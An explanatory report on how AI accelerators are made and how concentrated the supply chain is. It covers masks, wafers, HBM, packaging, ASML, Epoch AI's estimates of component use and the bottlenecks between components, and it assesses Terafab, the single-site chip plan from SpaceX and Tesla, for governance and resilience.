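# Single-site chip factories and multi-country supply chains: what concentrated AI chip production means for governance and resilience

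## How an AI chip is made, and four meanings of concentration

An AI accelerator is a package of several chips that trains or runs AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. The package contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory, which supply them with data. Different firms usually make these parts, often in different countries, before a separate step joins them. Terafab, a plan that Elon Musk's companies announced in March 2026, would put nearly all of the steps on one site. Whether that would make the supply of AI chips easier for governments to control or more fragile depends on what the steps are and what people mean by a "concentrated" supply.

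This section uses Nvidia's B300 as its example. The chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) totaling 288 gigabytes. Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and has other companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the B300's logic dies, is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

### Design and masks

Design begins with a specification and ends with a layout file, a drawing of every layer of the chip. The designers then send this file to the foundry, a step called the tape-out. Design varies in length more than any other stage. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers in October 2024 and hoped for its first chip by 2026, which suggests about two years, including manufacture. A tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, and the finished chip arrives about six months later, according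 to TechNode (2025), relaying Reuters. If the chip does not work, the designers have to find the fault and repeat the tape-out.

A mask shop uses the chip's layout to turn blank plates into a set of photomasks, patterned plates that transmit or reflect light to print the layers of the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* of mask makers, now some years old, gave an average of 76 masks per set for chips of the 7 to 10 nanometre generations, and nearly twelve days to make one mask. Making them one at a time would take two and a half years, but mask shops work on many plates at once and finish a set in weeks. Leading-edge chips have since come to need fewer masks because, as Aki Fujimura of the software firm D2S explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints in one exposure what the older light needs two or three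 to print. Inspection matters more here than almost anywhere else in the chain, because one mask exposes many thousands of wafers and, as *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* points out, any defect on it ends up on every chip.

### Logic wafers and yield

The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which start as blank polished discs 300 millimetres across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist and project the mask's pattern onto the resist. They then wash away part of the resist, etch the pattern into the layer beneath and, for some layers, fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. An advanced logic wafer may go through lithography 80 times or more, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor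 device manufacture*.

That repetition explains why the work takes months. EmbeddedRelated quotes Robert Leachman of UC Berkeley as saying that each mask layer takes 1 to 1.5 days on average, so 80 layers need 80 to 120 days. The same article cites the US Semiconductor Industry Association's figures of 14 to 20 weeks and up to 1,400 steps for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for the newest generation, 2 nanometres. For most of that time, the wafer is waiting for a machine. A fab could shorten the queues by starting fewer wafers, but then expensive equipment would stand idle.

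At the end, probes touch the contacts of each die on the wafer and record which dies work, and then a saw cuts the wafer into dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that testing and cutting take one to four weeks.

The share of dies that work is the yield, and the arithmetic is short:

good dies = dies per wafer × yield

A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If 70% of them work, the wafer yields 60 × 0.70 = 42 good dies, enough for 21 B300s at two dies each. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, so the same wafer could yield 30 to 51 good dies. At Epoch's median price of $17,500 for a wafer of this generation, a good die costs about $580 at the lowest yield and about $340 at the highest. Larger dies mean fewer good dies per wafer,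 because fewer fit and each is more likely to contain a defect.

A die with a flaw can still count as good. Nvidia shipped every A100 and H100 GPU with about 10% of the chip switched off, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which lets it sell dies with a flaw in the unused part. Reaching a commercial yield also takes time. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts it at about a year from tape-out for advanced processes, compared with three to six months for older ones.

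### Memory, and why it needs another fab

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. They also start with blank wafers, but they print DRAM, ordinary working memory that stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, accessed through a transistor. Hsu (2025) describes the second round of work that HBM then needs. The maker etches vertical holes in the silicon and fills them with copper, adds wiring and solder bumps, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down its back. It then adds bumps to the other side, removes the carrier, and stacks and moulds the dies. The ground-down dies are 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), and 8 or 12 of them usually sit on a base die that handles data traffic with the processor.

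All this makes HBM slow to produce and increases the wafer capacity it needs. I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports that HBM takes more than two quarters to go from wafer start to finished stack, and that its yield is 20 to 30% below that of standard memory. According to Micron, as reported by S&P Global (2026), HBM takes over three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. This is partly because the copper-filled holes take up room that could have held memory cells.

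A company can in principle own both logic and memory lines, but it cannot simply make one product on a line built for the other. A logic process is designed to produce fast transistors and many layers of wiring, while a DRAM process is designed to produce dense, cheap capacitors that hold their charge, and making these capacitors takes heat that can damage nearby structures. The research centre imec notes that a logic process cannot be copied directly for the transistors around a conventional memory array, because they must survive 550 to 600°C for several hours, leak very little current and stay cheap. *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025) explains that logic made in a DRAM process switches more slowly, because its transistors have thicker insulation and longer channels, and that it has few metal layers to connect them. A site that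 made both would need two sets of recipes and, to a large extent, two sets of machines.

The divide between memory and logic manufacturing is narrowing. *Advancing DRAM Performance With Logic-Class Technologies* (Varghese, 2026) describes memory makers building the array and its surrounding circuits on separate wafers, then bonding the two, so that the transistors are not exposed to the heat. Varghese works for Applied Materials, which sells machines to both industries and stands to gain from the trend. But the old division of labour persists within a single stack of the newest HBM. TrendForce says the base die needs such fine connections that memory makers turn to foundries such as TSMC for it, because the equipment would cost too much for occasional use.

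### Packaging and testing

Advanced packaging joins logic and memory closely in one package to make an accelerator. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, tested logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the short, dense wiring between them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* explains that a fab makes the interposer much as it makes a chip, but without transistors. The whole assembly sits on a substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. Packaging, final assembly and final testing can't begin until the memory arrives, and Epoch AI estimates that they take about eight weeks.

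A packaging failure is expensive because it also wastes good parts. Epoch AI assumes packaging yields of 95 to 99% for the mature form of CoWoS, and somewhat lower yields for the newer form used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300. Assuming 95% for simplicity, Nvidia needs 2,000 ÷ (60 × 0.70 × 0.95), or about 50 logic wafers, to ship 1,000 B300s. It also has to start about 1,053 packages, and the 53 that fail waste more than 400 stacks of HBM. Memory made up 60% of what the four largest US designers of AI chips spent on components in 2025, so it probably accounts for most of the cost of a failed package.

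The stages from blank logic wafer to tested accelerator add up to roughly 23 to 32 weeks, consistent with TechNode's figure of six months. A new product takes longer to reach volume production. In August 2025, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the chips of its Rubin platform were "in fab". It declared the platform in full production in early June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*.

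### Four things that "concentrated" can mean

People use "concentration" for at least four different arrangements. These tend to occur together in the AI chip industry, so the clearest examples of some of them come from other industries.

**Vertical integration** means that one owner controls several successive steps. Texas Instruments designs its chips, makes most of them in its own fabs and packages many of them in its own plants. Those fabs and plants are spread across the United States and Asia, so no single site does everything. The company also has many rivals, including Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, so customers can often buy elsewhere.

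**Co-location** means that several steps take place on one site, whoever owns them. At the truck plant that Volkswagen opened in Resende, Brazil, in 1996, independent suppliers fitted their own axles, engines and cabs on the assembly line. Many other firms in many countries also made trucks and truck parts. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, combines co-location with vertical integration. Tom's Hardware reports that the company plans to make wafers and package them at one plant in Hokkaido. Even at the planned 25,000 wafers a month, it would be one foundry among several.

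**Supplier concentration** means that few firms can perform a given step. Airbus and Boeing assemble nearly all large passenger jets, so an airline has almost no other source if neither will sell to it. The supply chain still has no single location or owner, because the two firms' final assembly lines are in France, Germany, the United States and China, and other companies make the engines.

**Geographic concentration** means that a step takes place in few locations. Hundreds of independent workshops in and around Sialkot, Pakistan, stitch a large share of the world's hand-sewn footballs. Buyers can make these workshops compete with each other, but a flood would hit them all. Production of the hardware around AI chips is also geographically concentrated, though less so. NVIDIA says the supply chain for its Rubin systems includes more than 350 factories across 30 countries, with 150 partners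 in Taiwan alone.

### Governance and resilience

Governance here means the ability of states to see, limit or condition the supply of AI chips. Supply can be hard to see. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI has to estimate it from analysts' reports, though a government with legal powers could ask for more information. States can limit supply through export controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US controls effectively closed that market. States can also allow sales on conditions. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a seller seeking a US licence to export Nvidia's H200 to China has to show that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers.

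A state that wants to do any of this looks for a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop or set conditions on everything after it. Supplier concentration creates chokepoints wherever the factories are, provided the state has some legal authority over the firms. Vertical integration, in which one owner takes over successive steps, turns sales between companies into transfers inside one company. Outsiders may then lose the invoices and customs records that let them count chips, but they also have fewer companies to inspect.

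A supply chain's resilience is measured by how much output it loses in a shock, and for how long. A chain that loses a fifth of its output for ten weeks loses as many chips as one that stops completely for two weeks, though customers may find the complete stop harder to bear. The damage from an earthquake depends on where the plants are, not on how many companies own them. An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, so a second logic fab doesn't help while the only packaging plant is shut.

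Long production times delay both the recovery from an accident and the shortage it causes. If an accident ruins the wafers inside a logic fab, the replacements need another 14 to 20 weeks there, followed by testing and packaging. Meanwhile the packaging plant can work through the dies it already has, so customers feel the shortage some weeks after the accident. Stocks can lengthen that delay. Makers of industrial chips keep tested wafers in a "die bank", and EmbeddedRelated reports that one maker told investors this costs about a tenth as much as holding finished parts. A die bank suits a chip that will sell for fifteen years but works less well for an AI accelerator, because Nvidia brings out a new generation every year and the stock would soon be out of date.

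## The multi-country chain behind today's AI accelerators

Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators is Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) reported that it began shipping the chips, in racks of 72, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. They brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). A Rubin GPU has much the same layout as the B300, but TSMC makes the dies on its 3 nanometre process, and the memory is HBM4, a newer version of high-bandwidth memory. Companies from at least seven countries help make the GPU.

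### Firms and countries

| Step or input | Leading suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Blank plates for EUV masks | Hoya, AGC | Japan |
| Mask writers | NuFlare; IMS Nanofabrication | Japan; Austria |
| Photomasks | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Bare wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO; GlobalWafers; Siltronic; SK Siltron | Japan; Taiwan; Germany; South Korea |
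| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Package substrates | Ibiden; Unimicron, Kinsus; Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Japan; Taiwan; South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Final testing | KYEC | Taiwan |

The home country is where a company has its headquarters, which is not always where it makes the product. Micron, for example, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan.

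Nvidia sends the finished layout to TSMC, which has its own mask shop. An EUV mask starts as a plate from Hoya or AGC, coated with dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. These layers reflect EUV light, which ordinary glass would absorb. A particle trapped beneath them can ruin the plate, which is one reason so few firms make these plates. A mask writer then draws the pattern with electron beams. The newest writers use more than 250,000 beams at once because a single beam would take far too long to draw such fine detail.

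Bare wafers come from five large companies in four countries, so they are among the less concentrated inputs. Japanese companies make almost all EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating.

Nvidia certified all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as HBM4 suppliers in June 2026. Cortex Advisory, a firm that studies semiconductor supply chains, cites early estimates that SK hynix holds 60 to 70% of the Rubin allocation and Samsung 20 to 30%. That would leave Micron at most 20%, so Nvidia has less choice than the number of suppliers suggests.

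Makers of the substrate under the package buy insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that produces nearly all of it. They also need T-glass, a glass cloth that barely expands when heated, most of which comes from another Japanese firm, Nitto Boseki. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) lists T-glass and substrates among the materials that Nvidia secured before its competitors. Nvidia has since made agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more substrate capacity at existing factories.

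No country comes close to doing all of this, and most steps have only one to three serious suppliers. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic capacity, according to an estimate used by Epoch AI, and its position is even stronger at 3 nanometres. Samsung and Intel lag behind. Customers settle most designs one to three years before production, according to TrendForce, and a design made for TSMC's process needs substantial rework before Samsung can manufacture it. A customer who can't get enough chips from TSMC this year therefore can't simply switch to another manufacturer.

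The chain is also less divided than the number of countries suggests, because TSMC already controls several successive steps. It makes the masks, the logic dies, the interposers and even the base dies of SK hynix's HBM4 stacks, and then does the packaging. The main exception is the memory cells.

### ASML and the supply of EUV machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, according to ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026* (2026). It shipped only 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Every leading-edge logic fab in the world relies on that supply.

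Early in 2026, ASML aimed to make 60 EUV machines that year and 80 the next. By July, it put its 2026 capacity at around 65 of its standard "low-NA" EUV machines, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Together, these increases would allow it to make about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October, ASML said that even both increases would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

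ASML can't raise output by hiring alone, because it also depends on its suppliers. It has 5,100 of them, according to its *Strategic report*, and one, Zeiss of Germany, makes mirrors that no other company can supply. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML is shortening its tests, clearing research work out of its clean rooms and helping suppliers with their bottlenecks.

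Printing capacity has grown faster than the number of machines. ASML reports that its current standard model handles 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than the previous model's 160. Chip makers can also buy upgrades for machines they already own.

Memory makers now want EUV machines too. ASML says DRAM producers adopted EUV more widely in 2025 as the cost of each exposure fell. Logic and memory are separate steps in the supply chain, but manufacturers of both now order machines from ASML in Veldhoven when they expand.

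### How much of the supply AI chips use

The best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. They cover the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and three components: HBM, CoWoS packaging and advanced logic (wafers of the 3 to 5 nanometre generations).

Epoch AI starts from chip sales, dividing revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips. It then adds the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock, since these have also used up capacity. It uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to work out how much wafer production, packaging and HBM that number requires. Finally, it divides each amount by the world's supply to get the four designers' share.

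Timing matters because supply is growing so fast. In its first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that a fab makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging and HBM enter the process about 8 weeks before shipment. It therefore compared chips shipped in 2025 with logic made roughly from September 2024 to August 2025.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input, such as a yield or a wafer price, a range of plausible values, then picks a random value from each range and calculates the shares. The latest version repeats this 10,000 times and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. That range reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but it does not account for mistaken assumptions in the model itself, such as one about Nvidia's inventory.

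The first estimate was that the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. In May 2026, Epoch AI released a more detailed explorer with quarterly figures. In those figures, the designers' share of CoWoS is roughly 80 to 85% after TSMC's expansion, which seems to contradict the first estimate.

The two figures mostly describe different periods. According to Epoch AI's explorer, the four designers took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and 83 to 86% for the rest of the year. Their share for 2025 as a whole was 87%. The remaining gap comes at least partly from different estimates of total supply. The first estimate included late 2024, when TSMC had less capacity, so it was based on a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers. The explorer's figures imply a supply of about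 640,000 for calendar 2025, of which the four designers used about 560,000. The same 560,000 wafers would be 93% of a supply of 600,000.

Logic's share fell in the same way, from 12% to about 10%. The explorer counts a logic wafer when it leaves the fab, about 10 weeks, rather than 16, before the chip ships. This is because Epoch AI infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC earns when it ships finished wafers.

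Epoch AI's estimates of CoWoS use are mostly close to outside estimates. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 81,000 wafers against JP Morgan's 96,000, possibly because JP Morgan includes other chips handled by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner. Epoch AI's annual figures are more reliable than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when it assumes each part entered production.

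Epoch AI also estimates what the four designers spent on components:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts of the chip package and board | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounts for almost two-thirds of the increase. Logic, the step people most often associate with AI chips, accounted for only about 13% of the money in 2025.

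### From packaging to memory to logic

Packaging was the first serious bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers were using practically every CoWoS wafer TSMC could process. TSMC then nearly doubled its capacity during 2025. By the middle of that year, some customers had spare stock from the older form of CoWoS, but the newer form that Blackwell requires remained in short supply.

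HBM took its place. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips carry more memory. A B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100. Nvidia's share of the market rose from 46% to 69% in a year. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines.

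Logic production lines were also busy in those years, but a designer who needed more capacity could outbid a phone maker. Apple alone probably used more 3 nanometre-class wafers in 2025 than all four designers' accelerators combined. The capacity left to bid for is shrinking, because Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and the newest chips from Google and AMD all use the 3 nanometre process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis figures that put AI at just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which also covers the older 4 and 5 nanometre wafers and counts only four designers' accelerators. SemiAnalysis also expected demand for 3 nanometre production to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some layers to other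 fabs to keep up.

In mid-2026, Cortex Advisory argued roughly that packaging had stopped being a problem when logic became one, though this account may be too neat. Citing TrendForce, Cortex expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year, and concluded that Nvidia certification now mattered more to memory makers than capacity.

Later reports indicate that capacity still mattered. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS as "extremely tight" in July. By September, CoWoS and the 3 and 2 nanometre processes were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). A 10% gap is an improvement on 20%, but it still leaves about one order in ten unfilled.

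The shortage has persisted even as capacity has grown. TSMC could process roughly 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the figure at 130,000 by the end of 2026, about nine times as many, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028. But accelerators have also grown larger, so each packaging wafer holds fewer of them.

Shortages of other parts are now holding up production too. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers and packaging.

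### Why more logic may yield no more accelerators

Because every accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, output follows whichever is scarcest:

accelerators = smallest of (sets of logic dies, packaging places, sets of HBM) × packaging yield

Suppose the makers of a B300-like chip have the following supplies in one month. The monthly quantities are invented, and 15 packages per packaging wafer is a round assumption. The 21 sets of good dies per logic wafer come from the earlier B300 example.

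| Component | Supply in one month | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 wafers × 21 sets of dies | 210,000 accelerators |
| Packaging | 12,000 wafers × 15 packages | 180,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 1.2 million stacks ÷ 8 | 150,000 accelerators |

Memory sets the limit. With a packaging yield of 95%, output is 150,000 × 0.95 = 142,500 accelerators.

If the foundry makes 20% more logic dies, it has enough for 252,000 accelerators, but output stays at 142,500. At $17,500 a wafer, the designer spends an extra $35 million that month on dies that go into storage.

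If the memory makers add 20% instead, there are enough stacks for 180,000 accelerators and output rises to 171,000. Packaging is then just as scarce as memory, so any further HBM would also go unused. A bottleneck can therefore move within a few months even when nothing goes wrong.

Better packaging yield increases output whichever component is scarce. Raising it from 95% to 97% in the original case gives 3,000 more accelerators from the same parts. When memory is short, a designer can also make more accelerators by putting fewer memory stacks in each, if customers will accept them.

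The formula leaves out stocks of dies or HBM, which can cover a shortfall for a while, but the basic limit still applies to large expansions. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of TSMC's 3 nanometre smartphone production to AI would provide the logic for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At eight stacks each, those GPUs would also need 5.6 million stacks of HBM4, and memory makers have little or nothing to spare. Any company that built a large logic fab but relied on others for memory and packaging would face the same limit.

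### What specialisation buys, and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of specialisation is that many customers share a fixed cost. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and sold 535 systems, including lithography, measuring and inspection machines, which works out to about €9 million of research and development per system. A chip maker that developed EUV for itself would have to spread similar spending over the few dozen machines it could use. TSMC similarly spreads the cost of a new process across chips for phones, PCs and AI.

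High volume also gives suppliers experience. Yields were low when TSMC introduced the form of CoWoS used in Blackwell, and Epoch AI reports that a mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024. A packaging company with several large customers finds such faults sooner and can apply at least some of what it learns to the next customer's product. ASML's faster machines likewise benefit every fab that buys them.

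Another advantage is pooled demand. Rising memory prices have weakened phone sales, and TSMC has been able to give some of the freed capacity to AI chips. If phone processors and accelerators were made in separate fabs, the phone fab would have had idle machines that the accelerator fab couldn't use. The advantage shrinks as AI chips take up more of the 3 nanometre lines, because there is less other business to balance them.

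Nobody is responsible for making the parts of the chain grow together. Each supplier has to guess how much the others will build, and it bears the loss if it builds too much. The surge in AI data centre construction began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. That caution looks like a mistake now, but it would have looked sensible if demand had fallen and left TSMC with empty fabs.

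Customers have to coordinate the supply chain instead, and some do it better than others. TrendForce credits Nvidia with spotting the shortages early and reserving wafers, packaging, memory and materials together. Google also had strong demand but was late to secure some components, which held back its growth. Reserving so much takes money. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, an amount few of its competitors could match.

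Buyers who reserve late have to wait or pay more. By July 2026, ASML was close to fully booked for 2027. Packaging equipment takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes work moving to other foundries, packaging companies and test houses. TrendForce names SPIL of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States among those that have gained packaging work. This eases pressure on packaging more than on leading-edge logic, where the alternatives are weaker.

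Dependence on a few suppliers also gives those suppliers' governments leverage, even when the inputs are inexpensive. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of EUV photoresist to South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix had almost no other source. Their fabs kept running, and Samsung reportedly bought some of its photoresist from a partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Japan lifted the restriction in 2023.

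## Terafab: a plan for masks, logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site

A chip buyer that depends on so few suppliers could try to own the scarce steps itself, and Terafab is the most ambitious plan to do so. SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, want to make photomasks, logic dies and memory at one site in Texas, package and test the chips there, and keep them for their own use. In its S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States, SpaceX described one kind of chip for Tesla's robots and cars and another for its own planned orbital data centres.

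The stated goal is to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of electric power. SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June, so one year's output would be about 700 times that capacity.

### From the launch to the building permits

The idea came up at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, and Musk launched the project in March 2026 as a fab near Austin costing about $20 billion. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, news coverage in April put the cost at $25 billion. In May, a public notice in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, listed $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion for the full site. The estimate had risen about sixfold in eight weeks, though by then it covered a much larger project.

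Intel joined in April. Musk has said that Terafab will use Intel's 14A process, which Intel is developing as the successor to the 18A process used in its newest PC chips. Six months after Intel joined, the companies had not revealed how they would work together, according to Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. In June, however, Tesla hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel, as a director for Terafab.

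On 6 August, Texas governor Greg Abbott announced the first phase in Grimes County, with an investment of more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that the finished site would have 100 million square feet of floor space, more than five times that of the largest building in the world. Terafab also has a research fab in Austin, where Musk said in October that he hoped to have a working test chip in May or June 2027. The chip would hold SRAM, a simple, repetitive kind of memory circuit that engineers use to find faults in a new process. Musk said he was targeting volume production at the Grimes County site in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars".

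The plans beyond that are larger and less firm. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab has informally told equipment makers it wants to process 700,000 memory wafers and more than 300,000 logic wafers a month. It has also told ASML it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026), citing The Information, values such an order at about $40 billion.

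| Part of the project | Plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin research fab | Test chip in May or June 2027 | No working chip yet; first EUV machine expected in 2027 |
| Grimes County, first phase | Volume production in the second half of 2028 | Permits filed, main construction about to start |
| Grimes County, full site | $119 billion | A commitment to the county of $5 billion by 2030 |
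| EUV machines | Up to 100 by 2030 | Talks with ASML; no announced order |
| Intel's 14A process | Basis for Terafab's logic chips | No published licence |

Reports differ on when construction began. KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) dates from August, but Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) still reported new permits and the opening of the construction window on 3 December. The August event may have been a ceremony or early site work.

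The date of the first EUV machine is also unclear. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* gave the date as mid-2027. According to the December reports, at least one machine has been delayed from the end of 2026 to early 2027. 东方财富网's *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (2026) attributes the delay to slow progress at Terafab, while 张 attributes it to ASML. Slow progress at Terafab seems the more likely cause, because Tom's Hardware warned in October that the machine could sit idle until workers finished the research fab.

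### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX filed the S-1 in May, two months after the launch. According to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), the company disclosed that it had only "a general framework" with Tesla. The two had not settled the financial terms, who would own the intellectual property or how long they would work together. Each project would need its own agreement on timing and spending. SpaceX also warned that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project", and that Terafab might not achieve its objectives.

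Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning there that a project might fail is weak evidence that it will. The absence of contract terms is more informative, because SpaceX would have had good reason to mention a signed contract with Intel or Tesla if it had one.

SpaceX also told investors that it might not be able to get enough AI chips elsewhere for its plans in orbit if Terafab fell short. It currently buys them from Nvidia. On an August earnings call, Musk said SpaceX had decided to build its computing capacity exclusively on Nvidia's hardware, and that its first AI satellites, due to launch in 2027, would carry a version of Nvidia's Rubin system. That leaves Terafab to supply chips for later satellites and for Tesla.

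The project has become somewhat firmer since May. In June, SpaceX signed an agreement with Grimes County to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, about 4% of the $119 billion in the public notice. But the company can leave on 30 days' notice, and capefearadvisors calculated in July that leaving then would have cost only about $10 million. That cost rises as SpaceX builds, because it would have to repay up to three years of tax relief.

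### How much time an on-site mask shop could save

Musk's main technical argument for a single site is speed. Engineers would make a mask, print a chip, test it, correct the design and make a new mask without sending anything elsewhere. 张 reports that Terafab aims to cut this cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks.

The table uses the stage times given earlier as a rough test. It assumes that a set of masks takes three weeks and that a 2 nanometre wafer spends 120 days, or about 17 weeks, in the fab. The second column of figures shows an impossible best case in which the masks are made instantly.

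| Stage | Usual time | With instant masks |
|---|---|---|
| Making the masks | 3 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Processing the wafers | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Testing and cutting | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 22 weeks | 19 weeks |

Even if masks took no time to make, the loop would shorten by only 3 of its 22 weeks, or about 14%. A mask shop still has to write, inspect and repair each mask wherever it is located. If having the shop on site saves a week of transport and queuing, the loop gets about 5% shorter. If the engineers need to test the complete package, packaging and final testing add about eight weeks, and the saving falls to about 3%.

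Mask-making accounts for more of the delay when a correction affects only the wiring. Chip makers can hold some wafers back before they print the wiring layers, then finish them with corrected masks. If 30 of 80 lithography passes remain, at 1 to 1.5 days each, they take four to six weeks. New masks add two weeks and testing adds one, so the correction takes seven to nine weeks, about a quarter of it spent on masks. An on-site mask shop could shorten that time noticeably, though chip makers already hold wafers back without one.

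A full loop of a few weeks is possible, but the time saved would come from shorter queues. To put a wafer through 80 passes in four weeks, a fab has to complete one about every 8 hours, compared with the usual 24 to 36. Wafers spend most of that usual time queuing, so a research fab with plenty of idle machines might reach this speed for a small batch. A simple test chip with fewer layers would take even less time. Engineers at the Austin fab could therefore learn quickly if its owners accept low output from expensive equipment. This approach will not work at the Grimes County fab if it is to produce chips in volume.

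None of these figures includes the time engineers need to find a fault and redesign the circuit. Having mask, wafer and packaging engineers on one site could shorten that time, but TSMC already does all three jobs within one company.

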